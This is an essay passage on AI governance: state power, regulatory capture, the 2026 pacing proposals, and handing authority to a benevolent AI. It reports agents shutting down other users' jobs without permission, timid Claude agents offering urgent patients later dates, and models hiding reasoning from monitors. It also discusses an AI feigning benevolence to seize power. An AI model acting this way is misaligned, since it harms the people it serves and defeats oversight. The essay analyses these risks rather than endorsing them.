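Some agents attacked others without being told to. In the computing task, agents built on GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more valuable work overall, but an agent that gets more done by cancelling your job does little to protect you. In the clinic, the Claude agents were often too timid. Many offered an urgent patient a later date or a place on a waiting list rather than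 move a routine appointment.

Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in computing teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. This is a bad sign for Dickens's plan, which requires a very large number of AIs to unite against a developer that cheats. However, the agents in the experiment were dividing a budget rather than facing a common enemy.

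The results are less informative about whether rivalry protects people from a tyrant. Paliskara and colleagues designed the shared agent to serve everyone, and didn't test what would happen if one user owned it. They measured how well groups used scarce resources, but people might accept some waste in return for an agent that nobody else can turn against them.

The remedies often worked well. With stricter instructions, the clinic's teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 95 per cent of the time, more often than the shared agent. In the programming task, agents did about as well without a leader as with one, as long as they all knew which work had priority. So separate agents can work together without a boss if they follow the same rules. But the researchers supplied those rules, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that real shared workspaces may not have a lead agent or such guidance. The programmers'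 agents also followed priorities set by a release manager. Rival owners who disagreed about priorities would first have to agree on who should set them.

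## Is a government strong enough to control AI a danger in itself?

Buterin's chip approvals, Dickens's treaty and Forethought's audits would all need an authority that could overrule the companies building the strongest AI. Libertarians object that such an authority could overrule everyone else too.

### The libertarian case

The investor Peter Thiel gave the best-known version of this view in a 2009 essay, *The Education of a Libertarian*. "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," he wrote. Thiel had argued for smaller government since he was a student, and had concluded that most voters would never choose it. He thought the prospects had been poor since 1920 because the number of welfare recipients had grown and women had gained the vote, and he considered both groups hard for libertarians to win over. He advised libertarians to escape from politics altogether, into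 cyberspace, outer space or settlements on the ocean. He later added that nobody should lose the vote, but that he had little hope that voting would make things better.

Thiel counts taxes as a loss of freedom but doesn't count women's right to vote as a gain. On a broader view of freedom, Americans have become much freer since 1920. But people can reject his history and still fear a powerful state, and there is better evidence for that fear.

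The US Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, to help the government find terrorists. The National Security Agency later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. The public found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a secret court order. An official oversight board found no case involving a terrorist threat to the country in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the investigation, and Congress ended it in 2015. Journalists, judges and legislators stopped the abuse, but only after an insider broke the law to reveal it. If AI systems had been doing Snowden's job, they might not have leaked the order, and the programme might still be secret.

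A second charge is that companies end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to control them, which economists call regulatory capture. From 1938, America's Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes. It received 79 applications to start new major airlines between 1950 and 1974 and approved none of them, which protected the existing airlines from competition. The investor Marc Andreessen made the same complaint about AI in 2023. He compared AI executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who got rich from Prohibition, and said they wanted a cartel that the government would protect from start-ups. The airline case also shows that voters' representatives can undo capture, though slowly. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, forty years after the board began controlling routes, and later abolished the board.

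Legislatures are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators were still debating it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had hardly considered, and the law did not enter into force until August 2024.

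A slow, captured government can still oppress people. Even if it is slow to restrain a company that donates to politicians, it can be quick to spy on its citizens. Majorities can oppress people too, as they did in Masley's imaginary town and in America's wartime internment camps.

In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, Thiel applied the argument to AI. He feared that people frightened of AI and other catastrophes would accept a totalitarian world government in return for safety. Douthat replied that such a ruler might use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. Douthat's reply is a good one because even a small state could buy the means of surveillance.

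### How many people would the state have to watch?

A state that can police AI may or may not be able to police everyone, depending on what it has to watch. Only a handful of companies can build the strongest models today, and they need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Inspectors could visit these centres without reading anybody's messages.

Inspectors may not always have so few organisations to watch. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) notes that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. Suppose a dangerous model needs $10 billion of computing to build today. If the trend continued, an equally capable one would cost about $55 million in five years and about $300,000 in ten, even if chips got no cheaper. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of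 organisations, and eventually individuals.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines what it might take to stop every dangerous individual. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would screen the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious.

The libertarian objection is therefore fairly weak against inspecting a few giant data centres in 2026, but it becomes much stronger if controlling AI requires monitoring every home. That possibility makes the air filters and vaccines Buterin proposes look more valuable, because the better defended people are by the time dangerous AI becomes cheap, the less the state will have to monitor them.

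### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose theory of democratisation Garfinkel borrowed, describe a contest between the state and society. A state much stronger than society becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that rules without restraint. If society is much stronger, the result is an "absent Leviathan", a state that can't keep order or protect anyone's rights. Liberty survives only in the narrow corridor between the two, where the state is capable and citizens can push back against it.

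Acemoglu and Robinson think rivalry between state and society keeps a country in the corridor. While the two are evenly matched, each has reason to get stronger. A state that wants to collect income tax builds a better bureaucracy, and taxpayers form parties and start newspapers to watch how it spends the money. If one side gets too far ahead, the other has little chance of winning and stops trying.

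A made-up example shows why a sudden advance in technology could be dangerous. Suppose the state starts with a strength of 50 and society with 45. Each gains 5 a year as long as the gap between them is 10 or less. If the gap is wider, the stronger side gains 5 a year and the weaker side loses 5.

| What AI does at the start | State's strength after five years | Society's strength after five years | Result |
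|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 70 | Liberty survives |
| Adds 20 to the state | 95 | 20 | Despotic Leviathan |
| Adds 20 to society | 25 | 90 | Absent Leviathan |
| Adds 20 to both | 95 | 90 | Liberty survives |

On this view, a government that has powerful AI is not a danger in itself. The danger comes when either the government or the public gets AI well before the other, because AI gives that side a one-time advantage and the gap between them keeps growing afterwards.

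Nobody can measure how wide the corridor is, which is a serious weakness in the theory. It is hard to tell how close a country is to the edge until it has left. The theory also counts very different groups as "society", including voters, churches, trade unions and AI companies. A company with a superintelligence could overpower the state without making the public any freer.

### Officials, agencies and elections

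Bullock and colleagues apply the corridor to AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. They expect this AI to change individual decisions by officials, the structure of government agencies and how voters influence both.

Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't enforce them every time. American drivers often roll past a stop sign at an empty junction, which is illegal but rarely leads to a fine. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and the company had to recall the software in 2022 because regulators could now see every time it did this. Bullock and colleagues worry that cheap monitoring could hold everybody to the letter of every law. They also see a benefit, since perfect enforcement would expose bad laws and encourage legislators to change them, but that depends on legislators having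 some reason to care.

Automated decisions can also repeat one mistake on a huge scale. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent unlawful debt notices to more than 400,000 people who had received welfare. Its software assumed people had earned the same amount every fortnight, which was often false. A more capable AI would probably avoid such a crude error. Bullock and colleagues suggest it could even make enforcement fairer. America's tax authority audits many poor families partly because their returns are simple enough for its software, and better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich. But if many agencies used the same model, a subtler flaw could harm people in all of them at once, and no court can punish an AI as it would a corrupt official.

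Inside an agency, the main danger is that a few people would control everything. A traditional ministry divides its work among thousands of officials, each with a defined job. An agency built around a single AI system could make as many copies of the system as it needed and share information among them instantly. The agency would work much faster, but only a few people would give the orders unless its designers deliberately divided control.

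But AI doesn't automatically make a state stronger. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI identified fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

For elections, Bullock and colleagues consider "digital twins", AI systems that learn a citizen's views and speak or vote for that person. A citizen could then influence hundreds of decisions that nobody has time to study. They suggest that a twin that was right 99 per cent of the time might be a reasonable proxy, but this holds only if the errors are independent. If one company made every twin and 1 per cent of them wrongly switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would move by two percentage points, more than Donald Trump's popular-vote margin of about 1.5 points in 2024.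 Whoever trained the twins could decide close elections without anyone noticing.

### If governments fall behind

Samuel Hammond, one of the three, thinks AI is more likely to leave liberal governments too weak than too strong. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he reasons that companies adopt AI faster than governments do, and that constitutions bar governments from doing many things companies may do. For example, if there were a nearly perfect lie detector that worked from video, American police could make little use of it, because suspects have a right not to incriminate themselves, but an employer could secretly run it on a recording of a job interview.

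Hammond was an anarchist as a teenager but now thinks that individual liberty depends on a strong, limited state. He points out that Switzerland is very decentralised but orderly, while Afghanistan's weak state gave the Taliban an opening to provide order by force.

In a later part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond forecasts what will happen if the US government changes little. He starts from the difficulty of making private arrangements. Cities used to license taxis partly because passengers had no good way to judge a stranger's car. Ride-hailing apps made it easy to find drivers and check their ratings, and taxis' share of such trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to 10 per cent in five years. Hammond expects AI to displace many public services in the same way.

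In his forecast, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts in the 2030s, so people take their disputes to private AI judges. Tax revenue falls because AI accountants make everyone's affairs too complicated to audit. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and cameras. After 2040, many cities turn themselves into company towns that stop cars at checkpoints and test waste water for engineered germs, and residents who can't afford private security seldom leave. The army spends most of its time on threats inside the country. Eventually engineers in a private Californian city prepare to switch on a superintelligence, and no government can stop them.

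The taxi example supports Hammond less than it seems to, because New York lost control for only a few years. It regained much of it by limiting the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018 and then setting minimum pay for their drivers. Hammond also expected the largest models to be easy to control by around 2030. The employees who spoke to Mills describe them as hard to control, which makes a world of private fortresses look even more dangerous than Hammond forecast.

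One advantage of private organisations, according to Hammond, is that they don't have to respect people's rights as governments do. An airport can search everyone, and travellers accept this because they want to fly safely. But people can avoid an airport more easily than the town they live in. The railway-car manufacturer George Pullman owned the Illinois town where many of his workers lived. During the depression of the 1890s he cut their wages but not their rents, and they could not vote him out. They went on strike in 1894, and the federal government sent troops, who helped Pullman break the strike. Four years later the Illinois Supreme Court helped his tenants by ordering his company to sell most of the town.

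### Could people leave instead of voting?

Supporters of private cities would answer that anyone who dislikes the rules can move. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and contrasted it with "voice", trying to change things from within by complaining, protesting or voting. One vote almost never decides an election, but a family that moves gets different rules at once, and a government that loses enough taxpayers has a reason to improve.

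Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice. If a city's schools get worse, the parents who care most about education may be the first to leave. They are also the parents who would have complained most effectively, so the schools may get worse still for the children who remain.

East Germany shows how much power people have when they can leave, and how easily a ruler can take that power away. Around three million people, many of them young and skilled, left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. In 1989 another state, Hungary, gave East Germans a way out by opening its border with Austria, and they began to leave again in large numbers. Those who stayed held mass protests, and the government fell.

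The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but not the right to enter another one. The right to leave is therefore of little use unless another country will admit you. Rich people and skilled workers usually find one that will, but most refugees have a much harder time, and a singularity could leave almost everyone without skills that another country wants.

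People have tried to create new places where they can escape existing governments. In *The Network State* (2022), the investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes that online communities buy land around the world and eventually win diplomatic recognition. One of the closest real examples is Próspera, a privately run town on the Honduran island of Roatán that grew up under a 2013 law letting investors write many of their own rules. Honduras's congress repealed the law in 2022, and the country's supreme court struck it down two years later. Próspera's backers responded with a claim for nearly $11 billion, for which they had to rely on a trade agreement between governments.

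Libertarians who declared a republic on a Pacific reef in 1972 had no defence treaty, and Tonga took it over within months. Hammond expects any patchwork of small, voluntary jurisdictions to fail in a similar way. Stronger neighbours would conquer some of them, and the rest would merge and sign defence treaties until they became ordinary states. Nozick makes the same argument about protection agencies, which compete for customers rather than territory.

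Space is harder for an army to reach, but settlers on Mars would depend on whoever supplied their air. In the interview with Douthat, Thiel said that Elon Musk once saw Mars as a political alternative to Earth but stopped believing in it in 2024, because he decided that the American government and its AI would follow people there.

Even a secure right to leave couldn't replace a common rule about dangers that cross borders, though freedom to move is a good check on governments that treat their residents badly. People can escape a city's taxes by moving, but they can't escape a superintelligence or an engineered pandemic that way. AI companies can move too. If a developer could avoid safety rules by moving its data centres, countries competing for its business would have a reason to weaken their rules.

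### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down because competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

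Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

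On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to VandeHei and Allen (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026), the plan would let the government block training or releases, and would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

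The table shows how many new models a company could build in a year if it couldn't start one until the wait for the previous one had ended.

| Days needed to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The rule has most effect when AI has made research extremely fast, which is when people would most need the time. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has so far adopted only the 14-day version for itself, though it has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company could keep using its older models during the wait. It could also call a new model an update, so somebody would have to judge what counted as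 new.

These measures would police a few companies, whereas Bostrom's freedom tags would monitor everyone. The power to block training is the most open to abuse. A president could use it against a company that had refused to help with surveillance, as Anthropic refused the Department of War. Congress could make this harder by requiring the government to publish its reasons, allowing a quick appeal to the courts and making the power expire unless renewed.

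Amodei also wants to leave some power outside Washington. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and agrees with his view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. A captured federal agency could then do less damage, because a company would also have to persuade state legislators and juries.

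Two plans in Congress would be stricter. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). A ban gives officials less chance to favour their friends than a licence does, because nobody may go ahead. But the state would have to enforce a permanent ban indefinitely, watching more and more people as computing got cheaper. A cabinet department would also put much of the enforcement power under the president.

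### Captured, unlawful or undemocratic?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales but twice the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. If a law covered both, Sacks would be right. But Amodei proposes a law for frontier AI, and legislators could exempt any model that cost less than, say, $1 billion to train. Sacks's charge is therefore weak against Amodei's outline, though it could become strong if legislators later lowered the threshold. Some people would want them to, because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates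 have long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

Supporters of regulation also worry about industry capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Because both objections concern who writes the rules, they are reasons for legislators to draft their own with the help of their own experts, rather than to do nothing.

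The companies might prefer to agree on a slower pace among themselves, but that could be illegal. On 18 September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They say the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement when they publicly supported Amodei's first essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" but not to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). If the plaintiffs win, the government will be the only body that can slow the whole industry down.

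So far the US government has done little to regulate AI. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political intransigence in Washington after Amodei's first essay, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks later. Yet the government had been willing to punish Anthropic for refusing its demands. In terms of the narrow corridor, it has shown signs of both failures, because it is too weak to set rules for the industry but strong enough to threaten a company that displeased it.

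The journalist Garrison Lovely's complaint is the opposite of Sacks's. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that nobody voted for a project to build machines that replace people, and that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build them. Lovely doubts that any public would choose to automate its own labour or let AI improve itself without limit. In line with this view, a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to superintelligence, found that 64 per cent of American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe, or should never exist.

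One reply is that democracies don't normally vote on inventions in advance. Nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet, and legislators could still pass a ban if enough voters wanted one. But most inventors didn't believe their work might kill everybody. Lovely's complaint that Amodei is gambling with other people's lives without their consent should appeal to libertarians in particular. Even Nozick, who wanted only a minimal state, accepted that people may sometimes forbid others to impose serious risks on them, if they compensate those the ban disadvantages.

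Lovely also says that Amodei would apparently never accept a position fully subordinate to any government. Four days later, Amodei published his proposal to let the government block training. The veto this would give elected officials addresses only part of the charge, because Amodei still assumes that the project will go ahead.

### Limits on both state and company

In a television interview that Lovely quotes, Amodei said that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments, but thought it would take years. Other designs also try to limit both the state and the companies, and some could start sooner.

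The narrow corridor is a reason to give AI to those who watch the government as well as to the government. If a ministry makes 10,000 automated decisions a day, a court can't read them all, but it could use its own AI to check every one and pass the twenty strangest to a judge. The court's AI would need to come from a different supplier than the ministry's, so that one flaw or hidden loyalty didn't affect both. Bullock and colleagues want people to keep meaningful control over such systems, and recommend technology that lets someone check a specific fact without seeing everything else. An inspector could, for example, learn whether a data centre was training a model above the legal limit without seeing its customers' files. This would make it easier to police AI without policing everyone, though an ambitious government might still demand the files.

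Nick Bostrom proposed a different balance in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would build the AI under safety rules set by their host government, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. The host would promise not to seize the companies, and foreign shareholders would give other governments a reason to hold it to that promise. Bostrom considers the model very imperfect but more practical than a secret national project or a new international laboratory, especially if time is short. Part of the model already exists, since Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026 at $83 each, so many people outside the United States can own a little of the company.

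Open investment would spread the profits more widely than a government project in one country might. But shareholders vote in proportion to what they own, and the poorest half of the world owns almost nothing. A country could buy shares for its citizens, though a poor country couldn't buy many. The host government would still control the army, and its promise not to seize the company would be hard to enforce if it thought its survival was at stake. Bostrom's model would help deter a grab for power, but it would not give most people much say.

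The remaining approach is to limit what the AI itself will do for anyone. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has treated faithfulness to human intent as the foundation since its October 2026 revision. Under it, models should serve what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI and forbids it to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power over society. The constitution says that such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation, and it asks Claude to refuse to cooperate even if the request comes from Anthropic.

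That rule is meant to restore the protection people lose when machines replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. It applies to both presidents and chief executives, and it requires no surveillance of the public. But Anthropic wrote the rule and can change it, and nobody yet knows for sure whether training makes a model follow it under pressure. Claude would also have to decide which orders were legitimate. Anthropic tells it to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether elections, courts and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or secret. Those tests are sensible, but an elected government may reasonably ask why a private company should set them.

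Anthropic worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to collect suggestions for Claude's constitution from around 1,000 Americans. Lovely dismisses this as little more than market research, because the company decides whether to use the suggestions. Amodei has said that representative governments might one day contribute to the constitution, but that he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow.

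Legislatures are slow, which is a good reason not to let them write the whole document, since it needs frequent changes as models improve. Slowness matters much less if they write only a few lines, such as rules against helping to rig an election, defy a court or spy on the opposition, because those rules would hardly need to change from one model to the next. The evaluators Amodei wants embedded in every frontier company could then check that its models had learned the legislature's rules and that nobody had trained in an exception for the president or the chief executive.

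## Could the outcome be good without democracy, or bad with it?

An AI that refuses to help anyone rig an election is useful only if elections are worth protecting, and they might not be if a superintelligence cared about everyone and governed far better than any politician. If people could live well under such a ruler, a good singularity would not strictly need democracy. Democracy also might not be enough, since a country could hold honest elections throughout the singularity and still bring about something terrible, especially for people who can't vote in them.

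### A ruler who needs no restraint

The argument for rule by a benevolent AI is that elections, fixed laws and rights exist to protect people from selfish or foolish rulers. A well-aligned superintelligence would be neither, so these restraints would have drawbacks for people but no benefits.

Many Americans want hateful lies to stay legal, even though they see no value in them, because they don't trust officials to decide what to ban. A trustworthy ruler could ban the harmful lies and nothing else. Fixed laws also let people find out in advance what is legal, but a superintelligence could tell anyone who asked, which no ministry has the staff to do.

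The blogger Scott Alexander seems to accept the conclusion. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying that if we built a godlike AI and satisfied ourselves that it was fully aligned, we might as well ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues for handing power to AIs that reflect carefully on moral philosophy, because they would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit a horrendous wrong without noticing. This worry is well founded, since most societies accepted slavery for thousands of years and we probably accept things that our descendants will find just as shocking.

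### The row of November 2026

Some people who build AI expect to hand over power to it whether or not that is a good idea. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he didn't prefer permanent rule by an AI, but saw no other future once superintelligence existed and thought it was better than everyone dying. Teslo describes the result as a comfortable life in a civilisation whose direction people no longer decide.

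Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, but Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has noticed the same attitude, which he called a "silent consensus" in an October lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share it because they think AI rule is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Engineers may know more than the rest of us about whether AI rule is inevitable, but that gives them no special authority to judge whether it is good.

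The argument became a public row on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think people should do so in many cases. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should mostly stop driving once the cars are safer than human drivers. Anthropic replied that Dario Amodei has often argued for human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

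Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post in which he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*, he also argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, which he called a "terrible idea".

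Not everyone believed him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks his writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements are evidence against his denial. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Most of the remarks Mills collected concern particular tasks, such as safety-critical decisions. The main exception is a 2024 passage about an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Amodei offered this as one of several possibilities and said they all had many problems, so it is weak evidence that he wants AI to govern.

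Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing government to AI but often favours letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug without human help. It matters whether this distinction can last. Democracies already delegate in a similar way. The Bank of England has set interest rates since 1997, but elected ministers choose the inflation target, and Parliament can take the power back. An AI could set interest rates on the same terms. But if a government delegated ten thousand decisions like this and its officials forgot how to make them, the legal right to take them back would be of little use.

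Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz thinks the companies know that handing over power is a bad solution but have no better one. Mowshowitz knows of only one better alternative, which is not to build superintelligence. If that is right, people who insist on democracy should oppose building it. Those who think nobody can stop it can only hope that life under a benevolent AI can be good.

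### Who would choose its values?

A ruler can't simply do what is best, because people disagree about what that is, for example on assisted dying, eating meat and how much risk a mountaineer may take with her own life. A superintelligence could settle some disputes by finding out the facts, but others might remain even if everyone knew them all. The engineers who trained the AI would have to give it answers or choose how it would find its own, so until they finished, they would be governing as much as the AI.

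Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into this, and so far there is little sign of it. Williams says handing over power is extremely unpopular with the public, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support it. The estimate is only an impression, but even a much smaller share would be worrying if those people were training the AI.

The public could consent to AI rule in a referendum. In November 1852, about 97 per cent of French voters, by the official count, approved making Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte their emperor. He had already seized power and silenced much of the press, so the count is poor evidence of what they wanted. But even a fair vote would have bound children who had no say in it, and France got rid of him only after Prussia captured him in 1870. An AI could rule for far longer than his 18 years as emperor. According to EconoTimes'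 *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), Teslo also argues that a permanent transfer of power could stop later generations from making their own choices.

### Could anyone check that it was benevolent?

The comparison with self-driving cars is least convincing here, because nobody can hand over the world many times and count how often it goes wrong. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was safer. A company can drive that far, investigators can count the deaths, everyone agrees that deaths are bad, and a city can ban a dangerous car.

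People could start by letting an AI run a small town. They would learn something about its competence but much less about its intentions, because an AI that wanted to seize power would have good reason to govern the town well until it controlled the rest of the country. Mills reported earlier that unreleased models have sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them, which makes this concern harder to dismiss.

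Researchers may one day learn to read an AI's goals directly. People would then have better grounds for trusting it than for trusting any politician, since nobody can read a politician's mind. This is the most promising answer to the objection, particularly if teams in rival countries could read the goals separately and compare results. Most people would still have to trust what the researchers reported.

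People might not be able to understand the decisions of even an honest AI ruler. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A judge can strike down a law because she understands what it does. If no person can understand why the AI closed a hospital, people can only take its explanation on trust. Patients trust surgeons in a similar way, but they can ask for a second opinion beforehand and sue afterwards.

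### Taking the power back

People can be less sure that an AI is benevolent before they hand it power if they can later take that power back. Suppose democracy achieves 60 per cent of the best life possible, a benevolent AI achieves 100 per cent and a bad AI achieves nothing. If the choice is permanent, people should hand over power only if they are more than 60 per cent sure that the AI is benevolent. If they can dismiss a bad AI and return to democracy, but lose 10 percentage points in the process, they would end up with 50 per cent instead of nothing. It would then be worth trying the AI if they were more than 20 per cent sure that it was benevolent.

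| If the AI turns out to be bad, people get | Confidence they need before handing over power |
|---|---|
| 50, because they can dismiss it | 20% |
| 0, for good | 60% |
| −1,000, for good | 96% |

The last row covers an AI that does something much worse than leaving people with nothing. The numbers are invented, but they show why two people who trust an AI equally might disagree about putting it in charge.

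Voters would most need the power to dismiss a superintelligence if it had deceived them, but in that case it would not step down when told to. The power might still work on an AI that governed badly by mistake.

People could also lose the ability to govern while they still had the right to. A reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* thinks that people must keep their decision-making institutions if they want to be able to take power back, but that this probably won't be enough because the institutions will atrophy. A parliament that had decided nothing for forty years would have no members who had ever written a budget. A parliament might keep its skills if it kept control of some areas, such as schools and planning, and accepted that it would run them less well than the AI could.

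If voters could dismiss the AI, they would still have an elected government, just one that had hired a very capable administrator. An example of a good outcome without democracy therefore has to involve an AI that people can't remove, which is also the case in which a mistake would do the most harm.

### Being governed well and governing oneself

Suppose the AI somehow turned out to be kind, wise and permanent. Teslo objects that people would be materially safe but politically powerless. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he acts only with the master's permission. On this view, everyone living under a benevolent superintelligence would be unfree in the same way.

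But most people already have very little political power, as a reader replying to the Forethought essay pointed out. The reader also distinguished control over one's own life from control over the biggest questions in society. An AI could make the large decisions itself while leaving people free to choose their work, religion and friends. Each American who gave up the vote would lose about a 150-millionth of the say over who becomes president. People in autocracies would lose even less, and many of them would gain a great deal of personal freedom.

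The loss looks larger when we think of voters as a group. One American can't remove a president, but 80 million can, while no number of people could remove an irremovable AI. Whether that would spoil an otherwise wonderful world depends on one's values. Hundreds of thousands of people fled from mainland China to colonial Hong Kong, where they couldn't choose the governor, and many of them made good lives there. This doesn't show that people would trade democracy away, since they had none to give up, but it does suggest that a life without a vote can be good.

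Democracy is probably not strictly necessary. A permanent and benevolent AI government is conceivable, and many people would flourish under it. But nobody currently knows how to tell such an AI from one that is only pretending to be benevolent, so people can't rely on getting the benevolent one.

### The trouble with locking in democracy

People who distrust AI rulers might instead train a superintelligence to protect democracy and refuse any order to abolish it, but Dickens raises a dilemma. If the protection is weak, someone will get around it and become a tyrant, and if it is strong, people will not be able to replace democracy with something better.

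Democracies have locked in bad rules before. The US Constitution of 1787 prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. It still forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, so Wyoming's 590,000 people have as many senators as California's 39 million. In 1959, Swiss men voted against letting women vote in federal elections, and they didn't approve it until 1971. If a superintelligence had locked in Swiss democracy as it stood in the 1960s, Swiss women might never have been able to vote in federal elections.

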